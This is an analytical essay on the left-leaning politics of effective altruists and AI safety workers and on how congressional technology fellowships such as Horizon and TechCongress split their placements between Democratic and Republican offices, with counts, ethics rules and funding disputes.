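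The universalist explanation fits AI risk especially badly. An AI catastrophe would harm a person's family and country along with everyone else, so worrying about it doesn't require an unusual concern for strangers. Polling by Rethink Priorities seems to support this. Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of causes differed greatly for climate change, moderately for farmed animal welfare and global health, and only a little for AI risk.

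There is little sign that conservatives are more common among people who focus on AI, as they should be if effective altruism's other causes were what kept them away. In the 2017 EA Survey, respondents who gave AI high priority were about as left-leaning as the rest. In AE Studio's survey data, alignment researchers were much less likely than effective altruists to be progressive, but only 3% of the researchers were conservative. The other causes may help explain why effective altruists are more progressive than alignment researchers, but they do not explain why both groups have so few conservatives. AI safety may have few conservatives because it has recruited heavily through effective altruist and rationalist networks, which also have few.

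### Is "left" just a label?

One reader of the 2022 results called the skew an artifact. In this reader's view, educated city people say "left" or "center left" to show which group they belong to, but most effective altruists really believe in government by competent experts in a broadly liberal society. Moderate Republicans of an earlier generation would have agreed with much of that.

The theory has some merit, particularly for rationalists, who on average hold liberal views on abortion and immigration but slightly prefer lower taxes. Another reader objected that it doesn't explain why so many effective altruists choose "left" when "center left" is available, although the share choosing "left" has since fallen.

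Mislabelling is common enough in the wider public to make a difference. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,357 Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about values, without using their party. About 15% of Republicans landed in groups to the left of center, and a similar share of Democrats landed in groups to the right. If 15% of left-leaning American effective altruists held right-of-center values, the ratio of left to right would fall from 37 to 1 to about 5 to 1, but about 65% of the community would still be on the left.

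The true rate of mislabelling is probably lower, since someone who chooses "left" is describing their own views, not just a party. The two most liberal of the nine groups were both highly educated, so at least among the public, the educated left holds left-wing views as well as using the label. Surveying effective altruists about specific policies could settle how much of their lean is only in the label they choose.

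### Unwelcome or uninterested?

The most contentious explanation is that the movement puts conservatives off or makes too little effort to recruit them. One critic argued that many members would take a similar skew by race or sex as evidence of discrimination, but are reluctant to draw the same conclusion about politics. Others think the skew could sustain itself without any ill will, because people prefer groups that include others like themselves. A conservative who attends a first meeting and finds nobody who shares their politics may not come back.

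Evidence from people who have already joined can't settle what explains the skew. Right-leaning respondents from 2022 were less likely to respond again in 2024, but the numbers were small. Even if the whole difference reflected people leaving the community, an evenly balanced group would only reach a left-to-right ratio of about 3 to 1 after four years. Most of the skew must arise earlier, when people decide whether to join or soon afterwards, and the survey doesn't include conservatives who turn away at that stage.

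The Pulse polls reach people outside the movement, but they can't separate dislike of its ideas from dislike of its members either. Everyone read the same description, which didn't mention the members' politics. In discussing the 2022 results, the survey team proposed an experiment to help separate the two. Researchers would show people an account of an effective altruism conference whose attendees were either all prominently liberal or a mix of liberals and conservatives, then ask how interested they were in getting involved. If conservatives were more interested after reading about the mixed group, dislike of the members would be part of the problem, but if the mix made no difference to them, the ideas would be the likelier obstacle.

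## How does a fellow come to work for an office of one party?

A fellowship programme picks its fellows, who then look for offices that want them. The party split of placements depends on which offices the fellows approach, which offices make offers, and whether the programme has a target for each party.

### From application to offer

Horizon's process takes about a year. Binghamton University's notice gives the timetable for the 2027 cohort. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November, after written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March the new fellows train part-time, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They look for a host in April and May, and most start work in the summer.

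Applicants also choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Only congressional offices have a clear party, so this choice largely determines whether a fellow can be counted in a party split. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so none of them count toward either party.

Horizon's call for applicants doesn't mention political views. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy, the programme's first funder, said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't ask for a particular worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme does not screen for belief in long-term AI risks. Even if the early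 programme favoured people who worried about catastrophe, it would have been choosing them for their views about risk rather than their party.

During matching, fellows decide which hosts to pursue, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a host, and most receive several offers. The previous year's call, in PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, described a more active role for Horizon, saying that it "connects" fellows with prospective hosts. Zwetsloot says Horizon does not direct anyone to a particular office. That may well be true, but its introductions can still influence where fellows end up.

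The nonprofit TechCongress, which has placed technologists in Congress since 2016, publishes more about the office's role. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* lists the required materials as two essays, a policy memo and a résumé with the name removed, so that the first reviewers don't know who the applicant is. Two rounds of interviews follow. Fellows start looking for an office after three weeks of orientation.

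TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* describes the next step. TechCongress emails House and Senate offices the fellows' names, biographies and contact details, and fellows can also approach offices themselves. Each office follows its own hiring procedure and can interview as many fellows as it likes. It can host only one, so it makes one offer at a time and can make another if the first fellow declines. It doesn't need TechCongress' approval to make an offer.

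At the interview stage, fellows and offices can turn each other down over politics. TechCongress encourages fellows to find out whether an office's politics suit them. It asks offices not to inquire about age, sex, race, religion or anything else irrelevant to the job, but it doesn't list political views, which a senator's staff could reasonably consider relevant.

Fellows don't always get the placement they expect. Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. "This was totally unexpected," she recalled in QOSHE's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

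### Targets, free choice and one-party programmes

Programmes differ most in how much of the placement decision they leave to the fellows and the offices. The table compares Horizon and TechCongress with two others, one run by the American Political Science Association (APSA) and one by the ReNew Democracy Foundation.

| Programme | Possible hosts | How fellows find a host | Rule on party |
|---|---|---|---|
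| Horizon | Congress, agencies, think tanks | Fellows choose whom to approach, with introductions from Horizon | None in its call for applicants |
| TechCongress | Congress | Fellows and offices approach each other | Equal numbers for each party |
| APSA | Mostly Congress | Fellows run their own search | None in its placement guide |
| ReNew Democracy | House of Representatives | The foundation matches fellows with offices that have asked for one | Center-left offices only |

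TechCongress sets a target for each party's offices before choosing its fellows. Its call for the 2026 cohort, in WISP's *Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, sought up to 20 fellows, ten "to serve in Democratic offices" and ten for Republican ones. Sixteen arrived in January, and TechCongress (2026) said equal numbers would join each party's offices and committees. TechCongress' *About Us* also reports equal placements in "recent years".

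Fellows and offices choose each other, so it isn't clear how TechCongress places equal numbers with each party. Its guides don't mention a point at which one party's places run out. It may recruit some people with a particular party in mind, as the wording of the call suggests, or steer its introductions toward whichever party has fewer fellows. Either way, the even split reflects a target and shows little about which offices fellows would have picked without one. TechCongress also won't send an office fellows in consecutive years, so it has to keep finding willing hosts in both parties.

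APSA's fellows find their own offices. According to APSA's *Congressional Fellowship Placements*, they agree not to start looking until a training session in November, and they often have a post by December or early January. APSA's *Fellowship FAQs* says that applicants don't need to name an office, though they may mention a general interest such as foreign affairs. Without a target for the party split, it depends on the fellows' preferences and on which offices want them.

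ReNew Democracy Foundation's fellows are recent graduates who spend nine months in the House. In *THE APPLICATION IS NOW OPEN FOR the 2026 Fellowship*, the foundation promises them "pragmatic, solutions-oriented, center-left" offices. According to its *FAQ*, the foundation asks suitable offices whether they want a fellow and makes the match through a final interview. The hosts listed in its *Our Inaugural Fellows* include Democratic Representatives Morgan McGarvey, Nikema Williams and Lou Correa.

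A programme can set a party target and still let offices choose their own fellows. When the House set up a fellowship for relatives of service members who had died, it split the first ten places evenly between the parties but let each lawmaker's office pick its fellow, according to Roll Call's *Gold Star families find a place (and a desk) in House offices*. Other programmes openly match fellows with offices by politics. The application for NSL Forum's *2026 Congressional Fellows Program*, a summer scheme for students, asks for applicants' political leanings so that the organisers can find each of them a suitable office.

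Horizon lies between these designs. It has an obvious reason to want its placements split evenly between the parties, since critics accuse it of pushing an agenda, but its call does not commit it to an even split.

### Who may pay a congressional fellow?

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is a doubtful basis for fellowships in Congress, although the Washington Examiner and Politico both write that it allows nonprofits like Horizon to pay the salaries of fellows there as well as in the executive branch. The Act provides for temporary exchanges of staff between federal agencies and outside organisations, which can include nonprofits that advise or train governments, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

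The problem is that the Act's definition of a "federal agency" does not list members' offices or congressional committees. In the official text on GovInfo, the term covers executive agencies, military departments, federal courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not very similar to the Library of Congress.

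House ethics guidance provides a clearer basis for fellowships. The House Ethics Committee allows an office to accept temporary help from a fellow on a mid-career education programme while the fellow's employer pays their salary. Offices may also accept interns paid by an outside sponsor if the programme mainly benefits the interns' education. In both cases, the organisation running the programme should have no affiliation with a congressional office and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing.

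Under the House Ethics Committee's manual, House members may select or approve the fellows in their offices, but they may not raise or hand out money for a programme that places fellows there. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices*, an office doesn't usually create a fellowship on its own. Fellows whose salaries come from outside the House are not House employees, though the House Ethics Committee recommends that offices hold them to House rules. In the Senate, according to TechCongress, an office must register a fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and then file a form every quarter.

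Members decide which fellows to accept, so a programme can reach an even split only if enough offices in each party want its fellows. A funder is therefore more likely to have influence earlier, when the programme chooses and trains them. Open Philanthropy told Politico that it took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it paid the first cohort. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, still thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like a way to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, and he called for full disclosure.

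### Giving an office a party label

A member's personal office has the same party affiliation as the member. Most counts could group the few independents with the party whose meetings they attend.

Committees are more complicated because each has two staffs that hire separately. One works for the chair, who belongs to the majority party, and the other works for the ranking member, who leads the minority party's members on the committee. The day after the November 2026 election, while Republicans still ran the House Judiciary Committee, its Democratic staff began advertising for lawyers and investigators (Raw Story, *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout*, 2026).

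A committee's name is not enough to establish a fellow's party label. TechCongress lists Lacey Strahm as a 2022 fellow with the House Energy and Commerce Committee "under Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers", who was the committee's senior Republican. Democrats controlled the House that year, so anyone who labelled the post by the committee's majority would count it as Democratic.

Public lists often omit the information needed to avoid this mistake. Horizon's call lists the Senate Commerce Committee and the House select committee on China among past hosts without specifying which party's staff hosted the fellows. TechCongress gives the party for some fellows but not others, and its entry for a 2023 fellow at the Senate Finance Committee could refer to either party. It describes another post as "Majority Staff" of the China committee, so readers need to know which party held the House at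 the time. The LBJ School at the University of Texas includes the party in entries such as "House Foreign Affairs Committee (Republican Staff)".

Federal agencies work for the sitting president, but most of their employees are career officials who stay when a new president takes office. A count that labelled agencies by the president's party would have reclassified every agency fellow from Democratic to Republican on 20 January 2025, even if none of them had changed jobs.

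Think tanks have no party, though some have a clear ideology. Horizon fellows have worked at the Heritage Foundation, which is conservative, and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with no party affiliation. Counting a Heritage placement as Republican would mix ideology with party. The clearest party split counts only congressional posts, shows which party each committee fellow works for, and reports agencies and think tanks separately.

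### How elections change the supply of posts

Elections change how many offices each party has and which party runs the committees. In January 2025 Republicans took control of the White House and the Senate and kept the House. On Senate committees, Republican staff became the majority staff and Democratic staff became the minority staff.

The November 2026 elections will reverse much of this. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reports that Democrats also won 56 Senate seats. Republicans will have at least 173 House seats and 44 Senate seats. Four House races were still undecided on 22 November. At least 314 of the 535 voting members of Congress will therefore be Democrats, or about 59%, up from 49% after the 2024 elections.

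If 20 fellows were spread across members' personal offices in proportion to each party's number of members, about 12 would now work for Democrats, compared with about 10 before. To place ten with each party, a programme would have to place fellows with Republican members at about 1.4 times the rate it did with Democratic members. An even split would therefore take more deliberate effort in 2027 than in 2025.

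Committee posts will probably shift further, because the majority usually has the larger staff. *Now hiring* (Macagnone, 2026) describes Democrats recruiting dozens of lawyers and other aides to investigate the Trump administration. Congress has not yet set the committees' new budgets, but in 2025 the House spent $12.9 million on its Oversight committee and $13.1 million on Judiciary. Much of the new work will be legal, so demand for technologists may grow less than demand for staff overall.

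Newhouse (2026) reports on the wider hiring drive in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*. These vacancies don't directly create fellowships, since TechCongress says ethics rules bar fellows from replacing full-time employees, but they give people finishing a fellowship more chances of a permanent job. Republican committee staffs may become more eager to host fellows if their budgets shrink, because a fellow costs them nothing.

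The effect on each programme depends partly on its calendar. APSA's fellows look for offices between the election and the first weeks of the new Congress, when many new members are still setting up theirs. TechCongress's 2027 fellows arrive in January and start interviewing a few weeks later, and Horizon's don't begin until April. Fellows already in post can move between a committee's majority and minority staff without changing party. For example, a fellow who joined the Republican staff of a House committee for a year in summer 2026 would start in the majority and finish in the minority. A fellow whose host lost the election would need a new office.

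The midterms did not change who runs the executive branch, so Horizon fellows who go to agencies in 2027 will work for a Republican administration, even though most members of Congress will be Democrats. Counting those agency posts as Republican could make a cohort look balanced even if most of its congressional fellows worked for Democrats.

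## What party splits do the fellowships report?

In its 2025 and 2026 cohorts, TechCongress placed 15 fellows with Democrats, 13 with Republicans and one with a committee staff whose party it did not publish. These figures are easy to check because the programme names each fellow's host. Horizon gives no party split in its calls for applicants or its replies to reporters, but the Washington Examiner counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Both counts are close to even, though the Examiner's covers fewer than one in five Horizon fellows and the newspaper did not explain its method.

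### TechCongress in 2025 and 2026

TechCongress says it has placed equal numbers of fellows with the two parties "in recent years". It announces where each cohort will work, so outsiders can check this claim. The 2025 edition of its *Where They're Serving* lists 14 fellows, and the 2026 edition lists 15. Republicans controlled both chambers in both years, so the table counts a committee's majority staff as Republican and its minority staff as Democratic.

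| Cohort and host | Democratic | Republican | Party not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, members' offices | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025, committee staffs | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **2025, total** | **7** | **7** | **0** |
| 2026, members' offices | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2026, committee staffs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **2026, total** | **8** | **6** | **1** |

TechCongress's 2025 cohort split evenly, with seven fellows placed with Democrats and seven with Republicans. TechCongress listed the Democratic placements first and the Republican ones after them, which suggests that it was keeping its own tally.

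One of the 15 fellows in 2026 has no party label. That fellow works for the House Appropriations Committee, where the job includes making the full committee's public meetings more efficient. The majority runs those meetings, so this is probably a Republican post, though the work could also serve both sides. Counting it as Republican gives 8 Democratic posts and 7 Republican ones, the most even split possible with 15, while counting it as Democratic gives 9 and 6.

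An 8 to 7 split would also fit TechCongress's January plan to place eight of its 16 fellows with each party. The list has eight Democratic posts and is one fellow short, so the missing placement was probably Republican.

In both years, more fellows worked in the offices of individual Democratic members than Republican ones. Counting only these posts, where the senator's or representative's name makes the party obvious, would give a two-year split of 11 Democratic to 7 Republican instead of 15 to 13.

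Five of the 2025 fellows took permanent jobs in Congress, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*. Two joined Republican members and one joined a Democrat. The other two were hired by the committees where they had been fellows, one with the Republican staff and one with the Democratic staff. If each stayed with the same party's staff, three of the five hires went to Republicans and two to Democrats. Across all cohorts, 35 of 130 TechCongress fellows had become congressional staff by then.

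### How far back does the balance go?

Before 2025, TechCongress often named the committee that hosted a fellow without saying which party's staff the fellow joined. The next table covers every cohort with a full list of hosts. TechCongress published the lists for 2016 to 2023. The last two rows repeat the totals above.

| Cohorts | Fellows | Democratic | Republican | Committee, party not given |
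|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2020 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 2021 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 2022 | 20 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| 2025 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2026 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The 2021 row includes one fellow with no listed host, and the 2022 row includes one who worked for the House Digital Service, which belongs to neither party. The 2020 row leaves out four fellows in a one-time pandemic programme because TechCongress did not list their offices.

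TechCongress is right to limit its claim to recent years. Through 2021 it placed 30 fellows with Democrats and 19 with Republicans. If each post had been equally likely to go to either party, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The early imbalance is weak evidence that fellows preferred Democrats or that more Democrats wanted them, but the programme clearly wasn't placing equal numbers with each party.

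The 2022 and 2023 cohorts may have been balanced. An even split in 2023, with ten posts each, would require six of the nine unlabelled committee posts to have been Republican. Across all these cohorts, half of the committee posts with a known party (16 of 32) were Republican. At that rate, 2023 would have had about 11 or 12 Democratic posts and 8 or 9 Republican ones.

The 2024 cohorts are mostly missing. TechCongress's total of 130 fellows implies that they had about 20 fellows. The TechCongress blog profiles five from January 2024, of whom four worked for Democrats and one worked for the House Appropriations Committee, with no party given. The lean toward Democrats is probably an accident of which profiles are available. TechCongress's separate list of past hosts includes three Republicans (Andrew Garbarino, Mitt Romney and Todd Young) and two Democrats (Don Beyer and Peter Welch) who appear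 with no fellow in any other cohort, so they most likely hosted fellows in 2024. That would bring the known 2024 placements to six Democratic and three Republican, with about half the fellows still unaccounted for.

The list of past hosts includes 25 Democratic members and 17 Republican members, so 60% are Democrats. It gives no party for most committees and leaves out most of the 2025 hosts. It also counts each office once, so Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has hosted five fellows, counts the same as a member who has hosted one. Across the cohorts in the table, 44 fellows were in Democratic members' offices and 27 were in Republican members' offices, which puts 62% with Democrats. Both percentages make the programme look less balanced than it has recently been because they leave out the committees.

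### Horizon's nine and six

The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The article is undated, but it describes an August 2025 chip export bill as already part of the Senate's annual defense bill, so it probably appeared that autumn. The newspaper gave no source for the count and did not list the offices.

Press reports identify hosts for about a third of the 15 fellows. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* named two Republican senators (Mike Rounds and Todd Young) and two Democratic senators (Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal) with Horizon fellows. The Examiner added Jim Banks, a Republican. If the fellows in all five offices are among the 15, six of the other ten worked for Republicans and four for Democrats.

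A split of 9 to 6 is no evidence that Horizon favors Republicans. If each of the 15 posts were equally likely to go to either party, a gap of three or more would occur about 60% of the time.

It is unclear whether "offices held by Republicans" includes committee staffs. Horizon fellows have worked for at least four committees: House Foreign Affairs, House Science, Senate Commerce and the House select committee on China. If the Examiner left out all four committees, adding one fellow for each would produce a split between 13 to 6 and 9 to 10, depending on which party's staff each fellow joined. So either party could have hosted more Horizon fellows than the other.

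Horizon could easily let anyone check the party balance of its placements by publishing a table of congressional hosts that includes the party of each committee staff. Its website has profiles of its fellows, which Politico used for some of its reporting.

### Where are the other Horizon fellows?

Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni when it advertised for applicants in summer 2025. A year later it had more than 100, according to Binghamton University. The 15 congressional fellows counted by the Examiner were at most 18% of the 2025 total. The other 70 or more were in federal agencies or think tanks, had not yet started, or were missing from the newspaper's count.

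Many fellows were probably placed outside Congress, since only one of Horizon's three tracks leads there. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* is an evaluation for donors, written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows. It lists hosts including the House and Senate, three federal departments and three think tanks (Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Strategic and International Studies), but gives no numbers for any of them.

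A claim that Horizon's placements are balanced between the parties therefore applies to about 15 people. Even if accurate, it would describe little of the programme as a whole, because most of the fellows have worked in places that a party split does not cover.

### Fellows in the executive branch

Horizon fellows have worked in the executive branch under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but neither Horizon's calls for applicants nor the two newspapers' reports give a number for either administration.

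Fellows' posts under Biden are better documented. Politico reported that by October 2023 current and former fellows had gone to the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department. Founders Pledge adds the Commerce Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. It refers to Antony Blinken as Secretary of State, so it was probably describing placements under Biden too. Horizon began in 2022, so none of its fellows served in Trump's first term.

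The clearest case from Trump's second term is Brian O'Neil, who finished a master's degree in biological threats in 2025. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* reports that he would start at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, in June and then move to the executive branch. Because one fellow can have two hosts, as in his case, the number of fellows can differ from the number of posts.

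In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for a second programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible. *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (fundsforNGOs, 2026) describes one-year, full-time posts in AI security, cybersecurity and national security. If Horizon fills many of these posts, the number of its fellows serving under Trump could rise sharply without changing the congressional split.

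Some placements are hard to date. The Examiner mentions fellows at the White House and at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but doesn't give dates. Horizon's 2026 call lists DARPA, the military's research agency, as a past host, also without a year.

Trump officials' hostility to effective altruism has not removed Horizon's alumni from government. Horizon lists the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) among the places where former fellows have found full-time jobs. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, has called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian", Forlini reports. The department may not associate Horizon with effective altruism, or it may judge technical staff individually.

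### What do other programmes publish?

Few other programmes publish party totals for comparison. APSA links to its fellows' office assignments for every year since 2015–16, but its summary doesn't total them by party. APSA has no stated party target, so a count from those rosters would show how placements split without one. However, the count would cover more political scientists and health researchers than AI specialists.

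The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, runs a fellowship in Washington that has no host offices. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) explains that fellows spend the summer on a research project under an expert's guidance. Counting them as "placed" in Washington would increase the total without changing the party split.

Horizon and its first funder both told Politico that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also sponsor technology fellows in Congress. Politico's report gives no party split for either.

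Congressional offices can also hire AI fellows directly, without an outside programme. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced bills on AI safety, is recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff in the next Congress. Irwin (2026) reports in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that he appears to be the only House member hiring a personal aide to work solely on AI. The post will add to the AI expertise available to Republicans, but no programme's placement count will include it.

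### The dispute over Horizon

Horizon's critics object mainly to its funding and subject matter. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and was funding more than a dozen fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to the distant possibility that AI could destroy humanity and away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to one built by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and described the method as "planting various people in various places".

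A second worry was that the funders might gain from the rules. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, who finances Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought a licensing system for advanced AI would entrench the few companies able to comply. Blumenthal had proposed such a system with the Republican Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and the senator's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the plan.

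Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied a financial motive. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and not an investment, and that the proposed rules would burden the leading companies most. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to charity. These answers address the charge of self-enrichment better than the broader concern that one funder with strong views about AI was paying for a large share of the technical advice some senators received.

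Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policies and that senior staff supervised the fellow. Senator Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An office would probably say these things whether or not its fellow was influential, but Young's answer shows that not every Horizon fellow in Congress worked on AI.

Soon after Politico's report, Fortune published *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which said Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" seems too strong for the placements, since Politico found several of them on Horizon's own website. The article also said that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The grant of almost $3 million for Horizon's first cohort was about 4% of that, although a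 full-time adviser inside an office may have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist outside it.

The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in 2025 with a narrower case about export controls. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to stay in government. The newspaper also found that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. This was about four times the original grant and came either shortly before or after Horizon began to describe itself as independent of Open Philanthropy.

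The Examiner's evidence included the watchdog Tim Stretton's remark about a conflict of interest and Horizon's statement that its fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Both had appeared in Politico two years earlier, so neither was a response to the work on export controls. Horizon's statement that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" was new, and Horizon said the same of its donors.

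The wording of Horizon's denial also changed between the two articles. In 2023, the denial by its director, Remco Zwetsloot, covered only belief in long-term AI risks, so it did not rule out choosing only Democrats or only Republicans. The Examiner's version covered "ideological alignment", which would include party politics, but this was the newspaper's paraphrase, so it is unclear whether Horizon meant the denial to extend that far.

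An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays opposing heavy regulation of AI or the more apocalyptic arguments about it. The essays are better evidence than the anonymous account because anyone can read them, but they don't show how common such views are among the fellows.

Other critics on the right connect the fellows to the Democratic Party through their funders. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation attacked effective altruists for paying for "strategically placed policy fellows" and noted that Moskovitz had been one of Biden's biggest donors. The Examiner counted more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats. That is evidence against the idea that Horizon mainly serves Democrats, but not against the charge that the money comes from one side.

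An even party split would not resolve Stretton's objection either. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest, and that concern would apply equally in Republican and Democratic offices. TechCongress deals with this problem by taking no corporate money, letting no single funder provide more than 25% of its budget and giving funders no say in choosing fellows or offices. When Politico asked Zwetsloot what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, he did not answer.

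## What does the party of the host office say about the fellow?

The party of the host office is, by itself, very weak evidence of a fellow's own politics, because people sometimes take jobs with politicians they would not vote for. How often they do so depends on the programme. One California fellowship places people with legislators of their own party, so the office's party is a good guide to the fellow's. Horizon has no such rule, and nobody has published figures on its fellows' own politics.

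### Nine, six and anything from none to fifteen

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Even if that count is right, it is equally consistent with any number of right-leaning fellows from zero to fifteen, because right-leaning fellows could be working for Democrats and left-leaning or centrist fellows could be working for Republicans.

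To get from offices to fellows, you need to know how often people work for the other side. Let *r* be the share of fellows who lean right, *p* the share of those fellows who work for Republicans, and *q* the share of all other fellows who work for Republicans. Then

Republican share of posts = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*.

The count gives only the left side of this equation, 9 ÷ 15, or 60%. The table shows the result for different values of *q* if every right-leaning fellow works for a Republican (*p* = 100%).

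| Share of other fellows who work for Republicans | Right-leaning fellows among the fifteen |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 |
| 20% | 7 or 8 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 58% | fewer than 1 |
| 60% | 0 |

Nine placements in Republican offices mean nine Republican fellows only if no fellow works for the other party, as the top row assumes. If the fellows who aren't right-leaning ignore party, about half of them will end up in Republican offices, and the same count implies only three right-leaning fellows.

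The 2024 EA Survey, in which 4.5% of respondents leaned right, gives one possible starting point. If Horizon's fellows had the same politics, a group of fifteen would have a 50% chance of including no right-leaning people and a 35% chance of including exactly one. People who do not lean right would therefore typically hold at least eight of the nine Republican posts. Some of them would be centrists or libertarians, who might be comfortable working in a Republican office. But about ten or eleven of the fifteen would lean left, and there are only six Democratic posts, so at least four or five left-leaning fellows would be working for Republicans.

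Nobody has shown that the fellows resemble the survey's respondents. Horizon also recruits outside effective altruism, and its fellows have all chosen to work in Washington, unlike most effective altruists. A Republican office choosing between two equally able fellows may prefer the one who shares its views, and a programme that needs Republican hosts has a reason to recruit people those hosts will like. These factors could make the fellows more conservative than the survey suggests. If the fellows resembled Americans with postgraduate degrees, about four of the fifteen would be conservative, and moderates or liberals would still hold at least five of the nine Republican posts.

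### Where the office does reveal the fellow

Costa (2019), in *The California Assembly Fellowship Experience*, compared Democrats and Republicans in a programme that places 18 graduates a year with members of the California State Assembly. Of 1,116 former fellows, 146 answered the survey, and Costa reports them as 97 Democrats and 49 Republicans. But fellows were asked only for their host's party, not their own, and Costa used the answer for both.

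In California, the party of the host office is a reasonable guide to the fellow's own party. Fellows may seek a placement with the other party, but they rarely do, and Sacramento State, which runs the programme, advertises that it places fellows in offices of their own party. The two-to-one ratio among respondents also matches the usual ratio in a class.

The Democrats and Republicans had similar experiences. About nine in ten in each group found the fellowship better than they had expected, and 57% of the Democrats and 55% of the Republicans stayed on in the legislature immediately afterwards. But about 65% of the Democrats thought their party affiliation had given them an advantage, while 61% of the Republicans thought theirs had made the fellowship harder. This is unsurprising, because Democrats have controlled the Assembly for most of the past half-century. Only 13% of former fellows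 responded, and those with happy memories may have been more likely to do so, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between the parties.

The same university center runs a second fellowship, in the governor's administration, which places people regardless of their party. All of its fellows in a given year have the same host party. A reader who applied the Assembly's shortcut to this programme would conclude that every fellow belonged to the governor's party.

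*A Gamut of Leaders* (Caplan, 2021) recounts that the White House Fellows of 1969–70 were the first class to apply under a president of one party and serve under a president of the other. They applied under Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, and worked for the administration of Richard Nixon, a Republican.

Ordinary congressional staff are probably closer to the Assembly fellows. In *The Partisan Pipeline*, willeau reports hearing that staffers rarely switch parties and that doing so often ends their careers. A Roll Call advice column, *How and When to Switch Political Parties, Part 2* (2014), was more optimistic. It said that others would often label staffers by the party they worked for, but that staffers could change the label and that experience with both parties could be an asset. If switching hurts a career even slightly, someone who hopes to work for Democrats has a reason not to start with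 a Republican, so the choice of office is some evidence of the person's politics.

That evidence is probably weaker for fellows. They arrive as technical experts for a fixed term, and many have no party career to protect. Someone who has spent years studying chip exports may care more about a senator's committee seats than about party.

Members of Congress don't always care about their staff's politics either. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) cites research from the 1970s in which some representatives said they ignored ideology when hiring staff. Congress is far more polarised now, so this may have become less common. It would still be easier to ignore a biosecurity specialist's politics than a press secretary's.

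### Could nine out of fifteen be luck?

The two parties had almost equal numbers in Congress in 2025, so if fifteen fellows paid no attention to party, there would be about a 30% chance that nine or more of them ended up with Republican hosts. That chance would be the same however many of the fellows were conservatives.

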